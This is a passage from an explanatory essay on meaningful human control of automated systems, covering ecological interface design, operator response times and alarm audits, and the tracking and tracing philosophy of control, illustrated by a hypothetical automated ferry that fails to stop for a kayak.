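- To support reasoning, show the levels of the abstraction hierarchy and the links between them. Selecting the bar could bring up the ferry's load, its braking force and the condition of its sensors.

The best-known ecological display is for DURESS, a simulated process in which operators send water into two tanks, heat it and meet a demand for warm water from each. A conventional display shows the pipes, valves and readings. *what does an ecological interface look like* (2018) explains that Vicente organised the ecological display around balances of mass and energy. If 8 litres per second flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the volume has to rise by 2 litres per second. An operator who sees it is not rising knows there must be a leak or a faulty sensor, even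 if no designer anticipated that fault or set an alarm for it.

### Where the displays helped

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports the longest DURESS experiment, which lasted six months. One group used the ecological display and the other used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started up, tuned and shut down the process and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end, each group switched to the other's display. Overall, people using the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster. But individuals differed greatly, and a few talented people in one group can make its display look better.

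Later experiments help explain the result. Naikar reviewed controlled studies and found that ecological displays generally improved performance on complex or non-routine tasks, with no disadvantage on simple ones. In two studies, the benefit remained when both displays presented everything as letters and numbers, so attractive graphics cannot be the whole explanation. *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design* (Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita, 1995) reports two experiments on displays that combine physical and functional properties. Naikar lists it among the studies that found a benefit from the higher levels of the abstraction hierarchy. The more information from those levels a display contained, the better people performed.

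A power station is far more complicated than DURESS, which is a small simulated process. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested ecological displays in a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. Six licensed crews from an identical plant took part. Each crew trained for about seven hours and then worked through six scenarios over two days. The researchers compared three displays: a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with some added graphics, and an ecological display of the turbine side of the plant.

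Plant procedures could resolve the faults in three scenarios but not in the other three. In every scenario, something was going wrong for five to ten minutes before an alarm sounded. The crew then usually had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the problem. A process expert gave the turbine operator up to three points for each expected action, and the researchers statistically adjusted the scores for workload.

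| | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures could resolve the fault | Little difference between displays | Little difference |
| Procedures could not resolve the fault | Clear advantage for the ecological display | Little difference |

The combination of display, scenario type and phase accounted for 12% of the variance in the scores (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02). The display had no significant effect by itself.

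Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological display to help most when procedures could not resolve the fault, and its one clear advantage appeared in that situation. The theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm, but the experiment did not find one. They suggest that crews may have done proportionally less problem-solving after the alarm because they may have spent some of that time carrying out actions they had already planned. They also point out that the ecological display used the same controls as the traditional one. Either explanation is plausible, but they proposed both after seeing the results. The experiment had only six crews, so it needs repeating before a company relies on the size of the effect.

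Even so, the display usefully helped professionals notice trouble before any alarm. Bainbridge thought it nearly hopeless to expect people to monitor an automated process. But the detection phase lasted at most ten minutes, so the experiment did not test whether the display would still help after hours in which nothing happened.

### Where the benefit is missing or uncertain

The evidence on situation awareness is less clear. *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Kwok, 2007), from the same research programme, tested six licensed crews from the Swedish plant Forsmark 3 on three measures of awareness. Operators new to the ecological displays reached levels comparable to those with traditional displays. Kwok expected awareness to improve with more training, but the results do not show an advantage. Anokhin (2017) reports more favourable results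 from experiments at nuclear plants, with considerable reductions in mental load, reaction time and error rate.

The evidence for the method is also stronger for some types of work than for others. Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design*, reviewed more than thirty years of research and found large improvements where physical laws govern the work, as in process control. Researchers have mostly ignored work that depends on people's intentions, such as searching for information. A harbour involves both, since physics determines how far a ferry travels before it stops, while a kayaker's next turn depends on what the kayaker intends. The evidence therefore supports the bar in the ferry example much better than it would support a display meant to show where the kayaker was about to go.

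Showing people more information can also make them trust automation less than they should. *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarises an experiment by Borst, Bijsterbosch, van Paassen and Mulder (2017), in which controllers monitored automated advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Showing more links between the levels of the hierarchy helped them diagnose faulty advice in complex traffic, but it also led them to take over from the automation whether or not the advice was faulty. Rasmussen and Vicente would still consider a worker who chooses another safe solution to be in control, but unnecessary takeovers could worsen results for a company whose automation usually does better than its operators.

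### Teams that reorganise themselves

Unforeseen events may also require people to change who does what. In *Integrated System Design*, Naikar and Elix (2016) draw on field studies of teams that do this. On American aircraft carriers, the official structure is a strict hierarchy, but during complex operations junior sailors make critical decisions without asking their superiors. In a large fire department, the first captain to arrive takes command and builds a team as more crews come. Informal authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. In operating theatres, an anaesthetist may help the scrub nurse when the circulating nurse is busy.

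The fourth phase of standard cognitive work analysis divides work among people for recurring kinds of situation, so it can miss arrangements that would make sense only in an unexpected one. Naikar and Elix therefore added the diagram of work organisation possibilities. An analyst starts with the demands of the work and asks which of them each person or machine could take on, in any situation. The analyst excludes a possibility only if a lasting constraint prevents it, such as a missing qualification or a lack of access to the controls.

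For the ferry company, the diagram might show that a neighbouring operator in the shore centre could take over one ferry when a colleague is busy with another. This would work only if the neighbour's screen can show the ferry, the software accepts the neighbour's commands, and both operators have practised handing over. Naikar and Elix therefore want companies to use the diagram to coordinate the design of displays, teams, training and automation.

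The field studies are good evidence that skilled teams reorganise themselves, but they did not test the diagram. Naikar and Elix call for research to validate it and to find out whether companies can use it in practice. Flexible roles can also be hazardous, since two ferry operators may each believe the other has taken charge.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) extends these ideas to teams that include AI. Most models of automation describe one person and one machine, each with a fixed set of tasks, although what each can do depends on the circumstances. For example, a classifier might spot kayaks better than a tired operator in clear weather but worse in low sun. The paper predicts that people and machines will share more tasks as their abilities overlap, and will pass work back and forth as conditions change. It therefore proposes that people solve problems together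 with machines instead of only watching them and stepping in when they fail.

The argument relies heavily on an analogy with human teams. A nurse who steps into a colleague's role can usually tell when the job is too difficult and ask for help. Software would need a similar ability before a shore centre could let tasks move freely between the software and the operators. The field studies of carriers and hospitals provide no evidence that software has this ability.

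### Does the analysis tell designers what to build?

A practical designer could object that five phases of analysis still do not produce a display. *What Does an Ecological Interface Look Like?* compares four ecological interfaces, which have no common form. Naikar acknowledges that the method is hard to learn and to do well. By 2011, industry had adopted few ecological displays. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, who work in this tradition, discuss several usability concerns and misconceptions that arose from attempts to apply it.

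Defenders of the analysis can reply that it determines what a display must contain and leaves its appearance to the designer. The experiments that compared displays using only letters and numbers support this reply, because better content helped even without special graphics. In the ferry example, the hierarchy showed that the display should include stopping distance, which the company's display lacked, but it did not determine whether to show it as a bar, a shaded area or a countdown.

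This reply only partly answers the objection. Two competent teams could start with the same hierarchy, and one could draw a clear display while the other draws a confusing one, so a company still has to test its design with operators. Borst and colleagues expect the label "ecological" to become redundant as designers in general concentrate on helping people think productively. On that view, the analysis is a good way to find missing information, but the company still needs ordinary design skill to present it.

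### A learned component may have no structure to map

The other, more serious objection is that analysts may be unable to map a learned classifier as they can a water tank. The tank's behaviour follows known laws, but a classifier trained on millions of images follows statistical patterns in its training data that nobody may be able to state as constraints. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledges that such components can become unreliable when conditions differ from those in the training data, and that rare combinations of conditions are especially hard to train for. Rasmussen and Vicente most want people to have support in these situations.

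One reply is that the analyst should map the harbour and treat the classifier as one of the tools used there. The ferry needs the same distance to stop whichever classifier it uses. If the software proposes a course that brings the ferry within its stopping distance of a rock, the operator can see that the course is unsafe without knowing how the software produced it.

However, the display also depends on the classifier. If the classifier mistakes the kayak for a reflection and removes it from the chart, the operator sees a correctly drawn bar pointing at what looks like empty water. Naikar lists missing, noisy and failed sensors among the unsolved problems of ecological displays, and a learned classifier adds a failure that may leave no visible sign. The designer can reduce the danger by also showing unfiltered radar echoes and camera images. The company can also limit the ferry's speed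 so that it can always stop within the distance at which its sensors reliably detect small boats.

That distance has to come from tests because it cannot be derived from the laws of physics. An analyst can enter "detects kayaks at 200 metres in daylight" in the hierarchy as a measured limit and replace it whenever the supplier changes the software. The method therefore still works with learned components, but it loses some of its main advantage, because a test result is reliable only in conditions similar to those of the test, while a law of physics also holds in situations that nobody foresaw.

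### What the ferry operator could not see

Rasmussen and Vicente would find that the operator in the ferry case was free to act but could not see the limit that mattered. The override worked, and nobody had forced the operator to follow a single procedure, but the display did not show the stopping distance.

A bar showing the stopping distance might have saved the ten seconds that the operator needed. The nuclear experiment gives more reason to hope that the bar would help before the alarm, because the ecological display helped crews then and made little difference afterwards. An operator who saw the bar and the kayak converging before the alarm would have had more than 50 seconds to act. But the classifier would have had to keep the kayak on the chart, and the operator would have had to be looking at the right one of three ferries.

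The company was responsible for both conditions, because it had not told the operator about the changed classifier and had not arranged for a colleague to take over a ferry. In his multi-level framework for managing risk, Rasmussen later extended the search for constraints to companies and regulators. The first repair in the shore centre would be to show the stopping distance and the measured limits of detection on the same chart.

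## Control as an operator who understands and has time to act

Even a chart that shows every limit is useful only to an operator who has time to read it and act. Human factors engineers, who design equipment and work around what people can and cannot do, count that time as part of control. Johnsen and Park, who state this view most clearly, consider control meaningful if people, with their known abilities and limits, can avoid accidents that affect health, safety, security or the environment.

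The phrase about abilities and limits makes the definition demanding, because a working override gives control only if an ordinary operator, who may be tired or bored, can realise in time that the ferry has to stop. The operator who sleeps through a year of safe crossings also fails this test. But the definition covers only accidents, so a ferry that never hit anyone but regularly left wheelchair users on the quay could satisfy it.

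Johnsen and Park argue that meaningful human control is a more useful idea than "human oversight", the term in the EU's AI Act, because it covers how companies design technology and organise work. They acknowledge that the Act also requires designers to build systems that people can monitor and intervene in, so the difference is that their concept extends to staffing, training and learning from accidents. Their evidence comes from a literature review, expert interviews and case studies, and they did not compare how systems perform under the two approaches.

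### Three levels of situation awareness

The American engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Each level builds on the one before. For example, an operator who has not noticed a kayak cannot predict whether the ferry will hit it.

To measure awareness, researchers often use a method that Endsley developed, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. They run a simulation, freeze it at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions about the situation. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record of what was true at that moment, and restart the simulation. After enough stops, they can compare two displays by the share of correct answers at each level. For the ferry operator, the questions might be these:

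| Level | What the operator must do | Question while the screens are blank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Perception | Notice the important facts | Which ferry has an object ahead of it? |
| 2 Comprehension | Understand what they mean | Can that ferry still stop in time? |
| 3 Projection | Predict what comes next | Where will the ferry and the object be in 30 seconds? |

The operator in the ferry case might have answered the first question correctly soon after the alarm. The second would have been much harder to answer because the display did not show stopping distances.

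The main advantage of this method is that researchers do not have to rely on people's own impression of how well they understood, because someone who has missed a kayak does not know that it was there. However, blanking the screens makes it partly a memory test. An operator who can read a ferry's speed at a glance has little reason to remember it, and may give a wrong answer despite being in a good position to act. The method also does not show whether the operator could have acted on what they knew. A person can understand exactly what is about to happen and have no time left to prevent it, so engineers have to measure the available time separately.

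### From the first plan to the last test

Johnsen and Park order their recommendations by the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures by how well they work. Eliminating the hazard comes first, then replacing it with something safer, then engineering measures such as alarms and displays, then procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. A ferry company following this order would consider a route away from the kayak club before training its operators on alarms.

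The first design step is to decide what the project includes. Johnsen and Park want companies to plan people, technology and organisation together, including which tasks go to people and which to machines. If the ferry company planned only the vessels and their software, it would probably settle the number of ferries per operator as a staffing question, after engineers had fixed the displays and alarms.

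The next step is safety-critical task analysis. The analyst breaks down a task that could lead to an accident if done badly, and asks what information each step needs and how it could go wrong. A timeline then shows how long the steps take together. Suppose the 60 seconds in the ferry case consisted of 10 seconds to find the right ferry on the screen, 20 to identify the object on camera, 25 to judge whether the ferry could still stop, and 5 to press the button. An analyst who had timed this task in a simulator before the ferries entered service would have seen that the steps did not fit into 50 seconds. The timeline would also have shown where to save time, since a display of stopping distances could remove most of the 25 seconds.

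Analysts also need to know how the task fits into the rest of the shift. If two ferries raised alarms at the same time and the operator handled them one at a time, the second would wait a minute before anyone looked at it. Engineers often measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's demands, including mental effort and time pressure. Johnsen and Park want companies to assess boredom too, because an operator who has had nothing to do for hours may respond slowly to a surprise.

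Engineers then test the displays and alarms with the people who will use them, including under simulated faults and unusual conditions. Johnsen and Park present one ship's bridge as a model. Its designers interviewed and observed crews, tracked their eye movements and tried out prototypes in simulators. The bridge won safety and design awards, and its users were very satisfied. Johnsen and Park cite no accident figures for it, so the example is stronger evidence of crew satisfaction than of improved safety.

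Johnsen and Park also recommend that companies rate a system's human readiness level alongside its technology readiness level, both on scales from 1 to 9. The technology scale measures how far engineers have developed and proved the equipment, and the human scale measures how far they have adapted it to its users and tested it with them. After years of trials, automated ferries could score high on technology readiness but low on human readiness if nobody had tested whether one person can supervise three of them. Johnsen and Park write that the human scale ensures that workers are adequately trained, but a rating alone cannot ensure this, because a company under pressure to open a service can ignore a low score.

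### How much time is enough?

Johnsen and Park suggest that an operator typically needs two to ten minutes to handle an unexpected situation. They base the ten-minute figure on EEMUA 191, a guideline on alarm systems widely used in the process industries. They read it as allowing six high-priority alarms an hour, and conclude that each alarm needs ten minutes.

A limit on how often alarms may sound does not measure how long people take to deal with one. Embergsrud (2023), in *Erfaringer fra sektorvidt tilsyn med styring av alarmhåndtering og menneskelige faktorer*, a presentation for the Norwegian petroleum regulator, quotes an example from the same guideline in which an operator needs one minute per alarm on average, so an alarm every two minutes takes up half of the operator's time. The one minute is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows that the guideline allows for responses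 shorter than ten minutes. Its limits make more sense as a way to keep alarms from taking up all of the operator's time.

The two minutes come from US Airways Flight 1549, which lost almost all thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese near New York in January 2009. The pilots landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River and everyone on board survived. Johnsen and Park write that the crew took two minutes to decide what to do. They consider this an exceptional minimum because the pilots were very experienced and had an excellent cockpit.

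The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident. The timeline in the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) does not contain a single two-minute decision:

| Time after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | The captain takes over the controls |
| 17 seconds | He asks for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 1 minute | He tells air traffic control that they may end up in the Hudson |
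| About 1 minute 35 seconds | He asks about an airport in New Jersey |
| 2 minutes | He tells the cabin to brace for impact |
| 2 minutes 17 seconds | He tells air traffic control that they will be in the Hudson |
| 3 minutes 32 seconds | The aircraft touches the water |

The captain thought of the river within a minute and ruled out the last airport after a little more than two. He took about two minutes to commit himself, but he was also flying the aircraft, talking to the controller and trying to restart the engines with his first officer. One successful crew in one emergency is not enough evidence to establish the minimum time people need.

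The NTSB's simulator tests suggest a shorter time for a similar decision. Pilots who knew what was coming turned back towards an airport immediately after the bird strike, and 8 of 15 usable attempts ended in a successful landing. The investigators then added a 35-second delay to allow for a crew recognising how much thrust it had lost and choosing what to do. The only attempt with this delay failed. The tests show how quickly people can lose options while they are still working out what has happened, although the investigators assumed the 35 seconds and did not measure reaction times to get it.

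Johnsen and Park's third comparison is weaker. They argue that because automatic radar aids on ships take one to three minutes to identify a collision risk, a person in an unstructured setting cannot be expected to be faster (they treat driving as more structured). But a radar aid needs several sweeps to calculate another vessel's course, while a person looking at a camera image may recognise a kayak at once. The person may then need much longer to decide what to do.

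None of these figures is a universal minimum, so a company has to time its own operators, including the slower ones, on its own tasks. The figures are still a useful warning to a designer who has allowed 50 seconds for noticing, understanding and deciding, because a highly experienced crew took longer than that to mention the Hudson as a possibility.

### What auditors found in Norwegian control rooms

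In 2021, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, then called Ptil and now Havtil, audited 54 control rooms offshore and at onshore plants. Ptil's *Ansvar, kompetanse og vedlikehold av alarmhåndteringssystemer i kontrollrom* (2022) reports that only 22% of the control rooms met their companies' own alarm requirements, while 39% were well above the limits and 15% did not collect adequate data. The companies' limits were mostly looser than the standards recommend, so even the control rooms that met them may have had more alarms than the standards advise.

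During a disturbance, some operators received more than 500 alarms in ten minutes, or nearly one a second, which is too many for anyone to read. The guideline's target is fewer than ten in the first ten minutes, but this is hard to achieve. In a survey described in the guideline, only 2 of 37 operator consoles met it, although almost half met a separate target of one or two alarms per ten minutes.

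Many control rooms also had long lists of standing alarms, which remain active for more than a day. The two main standards recommend no more than five or ten. Companies' own limits could allow 20 or even 100 at the lower priorities, often because wells or equipment were out of service and nobody had changed the alarm settings. An operator who sees the same hundred warnings every day can easily overlook a new one.

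More than 60% of the companies had not analysed their operators' total workload, including the demands on attention and thinking. Some of the others relied on analyses up to 12 years old, from when they built the control room. A few planned to offer stress management courses to help operators cope with heavy alarm loads, but Ptil pointed out that a course does not remove any alarms. Those companies had gone straight to training and skipped the measures that rank above it in the hierarchy of controls.

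Johnsen and Park write that only one installation in this audit received no remarks. Ptil's report does not give this count, which depends on what qualifies as a remark. For example, *Gassco Nyhamna alarm management system in control room*, which Ptil published under its English name, PSA, lists no breach of the rules at that gas plant but one point for improvement.

The audit is strong evidence that companies often fail to maintain the conditions operators need, but weaker evidence of how many accidents result. Companies reported few incidents that they could link directly to alarm systems, although operators did overlook alarms when many came at once. Experienced operators may cope better than we would expect from the numbers. Companies may also fail to record an overlooked alarm as a cause, especially if they have never studied their operators' workload.

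Drilling rigs appear to be further behind. *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin* (Embergsrud, 2026) reports an audit of 42 drillers' cabins, where people operate drilling machinery from control chairs. Only 24% of the cabins used a tool to track how many alarms the driller had to handle, and most had no alarm targets. Embergsrud also warns that the targets in the standards come from process plants on land and may not suit a cabin, where people control moving machines. A ferry company that used these targets would face the same problem.

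Moving the operator ashore does not solve these problems. The trade magazine Offshore reports that the regulator found inadequate alarm monitoring and an outdated interface at an onshore control room supporting the Valemon field in the North Sea.

### Is "lost awareness" another name for human error?

Johnsen and Park cite a study by Sandhåland and colleagues (2015) of accidents involving supply ships in the oil and gas industry. In 13 of the 23 accidents, a cause was poor awareness at the first level, perception, meaning that someone failed to notice something important.

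Critics of the concept object that it explains very little. As with Rasmussen's accident cases, hindsight makes it easy to list what a crew missed and call it "lost situation awareness". The phrase sounds more scientific than "human error", but it still attributes the accident to the operator's mental lapse. The supply-ship figure is open to this objection because it does not show why the crews failed to notice. It also comes only from voyages that ended in accidents, and crews on safe voyages may miss the same things just as often.

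Johnsen and Park reply that engineers design awareness into a system. If an operator did not know an important fact, investigators should ask whether the display showed it, whether an alarm drew attention to it, and whether the operator had time to take it in. They add that designers have a moral duty to defend an operator who inherits a poor system.

The Hudson landing shows that this reply can lead to discoveries. The captain believed that he had kept to the recommended gliding speed, but he flew slower than that for most of the descent, and over the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper safety margin. The NTSB found that terrain warnings had suppressed the aircraft's low-speed warning, which an investigator could have missed by simply writing that he lost awareness of his airspeed. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines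 that were beyond saving, because nothing in the cockpit showed that they were. The three-page checklist was written for engine failure above 20,000 feet, and the crew ran out of time before reaching the part about landing on water.

Engineers and airlines can change all of these things, but not by telling pilots to be more aware. The findings also make the cockpit look less excellent than Johnsen and Park suggest. The NTSB attributed the good outcome mainly to fortunate circumstances, including calm water, good visibility, a very experienced crew and boats nearby.

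But people can blame poor design as automatically as they blame human error. Johnsen and Park rightly reject the claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents, because nobody has found a scientific basis for it. They then report that, in a discussion with the design researcher Don Norman, they assumed as a starting point that poor design causes 80% of all accidents, but they present no data for this figure either. The studies they cite put the share at 40 to 50%, and they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate because investigations vary so much in quality.

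Investigators can avoid this trap by naming the feature that misled the operator and testing whether a different design helps. For example, they could freeze a simulation and check whether more operators know that a ferry can no longer stop when they use a new display instead of the old one. If the new display makes no difference, they should look for another cause. Individuals still bear some responsibility. The "just culture" in EU aviation law, which Johnsen and Park recommend, protects people from punishment for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence. It would protect an operator who misread a confusing chart, but probably not one who had left the control room to watch a film.

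### How much warning the ferry operator needed

Human factors engineers would say that the ferry company never gave its operator meaningful control. The operator needed 60 seconds but had only 50, and the display left out the fact that was hardest to work out under pressure, so it was predictable that the operator would press stop too late.

An earlier alarm could give the operator two minutes before the last moment to press stop, but it would have to sound 160 seconds before impact. At 3 metres per second, that requires sensors that can recognise the kayak 480 metres away. Ten minutes would require 1,920 metres, which is longer than many harbour crossings, and the kayaker could change direction many times in that time. Ten minutes' warning is therefore of little use in a harbour, even if it suits a refinery where trouble develops slowly.

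Reducing the speed would be easier. At half the speed, the ferry's stopping distance would fall from 120 metres to at most 60. With the same sensors, the alarm would still sound 270 metres from the kayak, which leaves at least 210 metres before the ferry must start braking. At 1.5 metres per second, the operator would have at least 140 seconds to act. Passengers might not accept a crossing that takes twice as long, but the company could slow the ferries only where kayaks are common.

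The company would still have to test whether 140 seconds is enough for an operator with two other ferries to watch. It would also have to repeat the test after changes such as the supplier's new classifier, because a classifier that recognises kayaks later leaves the operator less time to act. For this reason, Johnsen and Park want companies to review suppliers' changes. Johnsen and Aminoff (2025) have since built the idea of meaningful human control into an update of CRIOP, a method for checking control rooms. If the tests showed operators could not reliably manage three ferries, the company would have to assign fewer ferries to each person or let the ferries stop by themselves.

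## Control as a system that follows human reasons

If the ferries stopped by themselves, the operator would no longer have to press a button in time, but it would be less obvious that anyone was in control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that people can control a system they never operate. They set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (the tracking condition), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it (the tracing condition). They wrote for policymakers and engineers who used the phrase "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory on which to base laws and designs.

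### Responsible people and their machines

The account starts from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has ordinary causes in biology and upbringing. In their theory, a person is responsible for an action if they had "guidance control" over it, which means that the process that led to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own.

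Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble in the street and know that they should help, but still be unable to leave the house. The phobia stops a good reason from affecting what they do, so they lack guidance control. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons belong to whoever did the brainwashing. By contrast, a person who settles an important question by tossing a coin does own the decision and is responsible for it, because they knowingly left it to chance.

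Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people who act through machines. Following philosophers who think that a person's mind can extend into their tools, they treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which its designers and users act. Compatibilism makes this possible because responsibility can then depend on a process that responds to reasons, part of which can run on a machine. If responsibility required a special power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine would end that responsibility.

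### The tracking condition

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching Federer lead Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leaves the room. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. The viewer returns, sees Federer win match point and turns off the television. Play later resumes and Federer wins again. The viewer's belief that Federer won this year's final is true and reasonable, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick held that a belief tracks the truth only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false.

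An autonomous system has to track two things in this way, the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of people. For one of the ferries, this would mean:

- If there were a kayak ahead, the ferry's software would detect it. If there were no kayak, the software would not report one.
- If people had good reason to stop for the object ahead, the ferry would stop. If they had no such reason, because the object was a patch of seaweed, it would carry on.

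One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but it relied on the snow that appeared in most of its training photographs of wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it failed the tracking condition despite its good results. Software that works with probabilities can still meet the condition, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

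Designers can also help a system meet the condition by changing its surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still track the relevant reasons on a road where automated vehicles have their own lane, because the situations it would get wrong do not arise there.

Meeting the condition does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot follow the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control because its behavior matches what the commander wants and the commander's reasons for wanting it, so the commander is clearly to blame.

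### The tracing condition

Philosophers already use the idea of tracing for drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to respond to reasons at the moment of a crash, but we can trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. The tracing condition extends this idea to many people and to machines. It requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets both of these descriptions:

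- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Airliners carry collision avoidance systems that make them swerve when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots can override the system but normally defer to it, because there is no time to deliberate. A pilot who has checked in advance what the system will let them do, and who knows they are responsible for relying on it, can meet the tracing condition even though the system chooses the manoeuvre. If a pilot could have checked but did not, responsibility for a later accident may trace back to that failure. Pilots also depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so responsibility sometimes traces back to them instead. Designers have a duty not to make the pilot's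 check impossible or unduly difficult.

The condition fails when the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume using it properly is the commanders' job. The commanders accept that job but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody is acting in bad faith, but no single person both knows what the weapon cannot do and expects to answer for its use. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

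A law that names a responsible person does not close the gap if that person cannot understand the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including how accurate the weapon is, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could take it over. They doubt that commanders could do this at present. A later paper from Delft, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), adds that the person needs practical skill as well as theoretical knowledge, and that the system should suit its users' abilities.

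### Controlling without touching, and touching without controlling

Engineers usually think of control as a causal relation, in which a controller steers a machine. Santoni de Sio and colleagues base control mainly on how closely the machine's behaviour follows people's reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes. A parliament that lowers the speed limit can therefore control every automated car that obeys the new limit, without steering any of them.

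A person can operate a system's controls without having meaningful control of it, like the person in Article 36's example who presses "fire" only because a computer indicates they should. A driver with a working steering wheel may also lack control because they are too disengaged to use it or misunderstand what the car can do.

On this account, control requires a causal link between people and the machine, as well as behaviour that matches their wishes. A ferry might behave exactly as a kayaker's mother would wish without her controlling it. The tracking condition excludes her if the ferry would have behaved the same way had her wishes been different. The tracing condition also excludes her, because it requires someone involved in designing or using the system, and she does neither. The causal link can run through design, regulation or training that happens long before the ferry sails.

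Surprisingly, on the philosophical account the ferry could still be under meaningful human control even though its operator sleeps through a year of safe crossings. The ferry would have to respond to the relevant reasons, and a designer or manager would have to meet the tracing condition. The operator would not be one of the people in control.

### A scale of reasons

In an automated system, several groups of people have reasons that might matter. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore arranged reasons on a scale, which Calvert describes. Proximal reasons concern how a system carries out its task from moment to moment, such as a driver's intention to turn left. Distal reasons concern why the system follows a strategy at all, and they include the values of society. They are more abstract and apply over longer periods. For the ferries, the scale might look like this, from the most distal reason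 to the most proximal:

| Whose reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Society | People on the water should be safe |
| Regulator | Ferries should go slowly near small boats |
| Company | Crossings should run on time with few staff |
| Operator, planning the morning | Use the shorter route today |
| Operator, watching the screen | Stop this ferry now |

The scale orders reasons by their distance from the controls, not by their importance, so it does not settle conflicts between them. For example, a ferry cannot both keep to the timetable, as the company wants, and slow down near some kayaks, as the operator wants. It follows the company's reason if it keeps its speed, and the operator's and society's if it slows down. Asking whether people control the ferry therefore makes little sense unless we specify which people.

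Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say an automated car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's personal reading of them. Where there is no such law, someone has to choose in advance which reasons the system should follow. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of software that scores job applicants from video interviews. An employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants may want a say in how they present themselves. They recommend that designers involve everyone affected and communicate the outcome carefully. This is sensible, but participants may still disagree afterwards.

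### Four properties a designer can work on

The tracking and tracing conditions are hard to use directly. An engineer cannot order a part that responds to moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include engineers, designers, computer scientists and philosophers, therefore derived four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. A ferry designer could start work on each of them in an ordinary week:

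| Property | First task for a ferry designer |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral operating domain and stays within it | Write down where and when the ferries may run, and where they could run but should not |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other | Put the operator's measured response time into the software that decides when to sound the alarm |
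| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility calls for | List what each person answers for, and check that they can actually do something about it |
| The software's actions link to decisions by people who know they are responsible | Record who approved each software change, and on what evidence |

The moral operating domain extends the car industry's "operational design domain", which is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, for which engineers have designed an automated system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought to do within those conditions. For example, a ferry might be technically able to cross the harbour during a swimming race, but the company could still decide that it should not. Engineers can enforce some of these limits with geofencing, which keeps a vehicle out of marked areas, or with software like that on aircraft,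 which blocks commands that would exceed the aircraft's safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce, so people must be able to recognise when the system is approaching one.

Incompatible pictures that people and software have of each other can be dangerous, even when each picture seems reasonable. A driver may believe the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, so nobody is driving. Designers also have to decide how detailed the software's picture of people should be. A car may only need to represent a pedestrian's position and path, or it may also need to estimate the pedestrian's age and intentions.

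The third property requires that a person's authority not exceed their ability, and that their responsibility not exceed their authority. A manager who is allowed to overrule hiring software but signs every recommendation unread has authority but isn't using the ability that should go with it.

The fourth property requires links in two directions. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should be able to trace an accident back to the decisions behind it. The paper acknowledges that this is probably more demanding than the original tracing condition. This property would also change daily work the most in many companies, because engineers would have to record both the settings they chose and their reasons.

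The four properties came from structured brainstorming. The paper illustrates them with automated cars and hiring software but does not test whether they improve control. According to the paper, a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee that control.

### What drivers still have to be able to do

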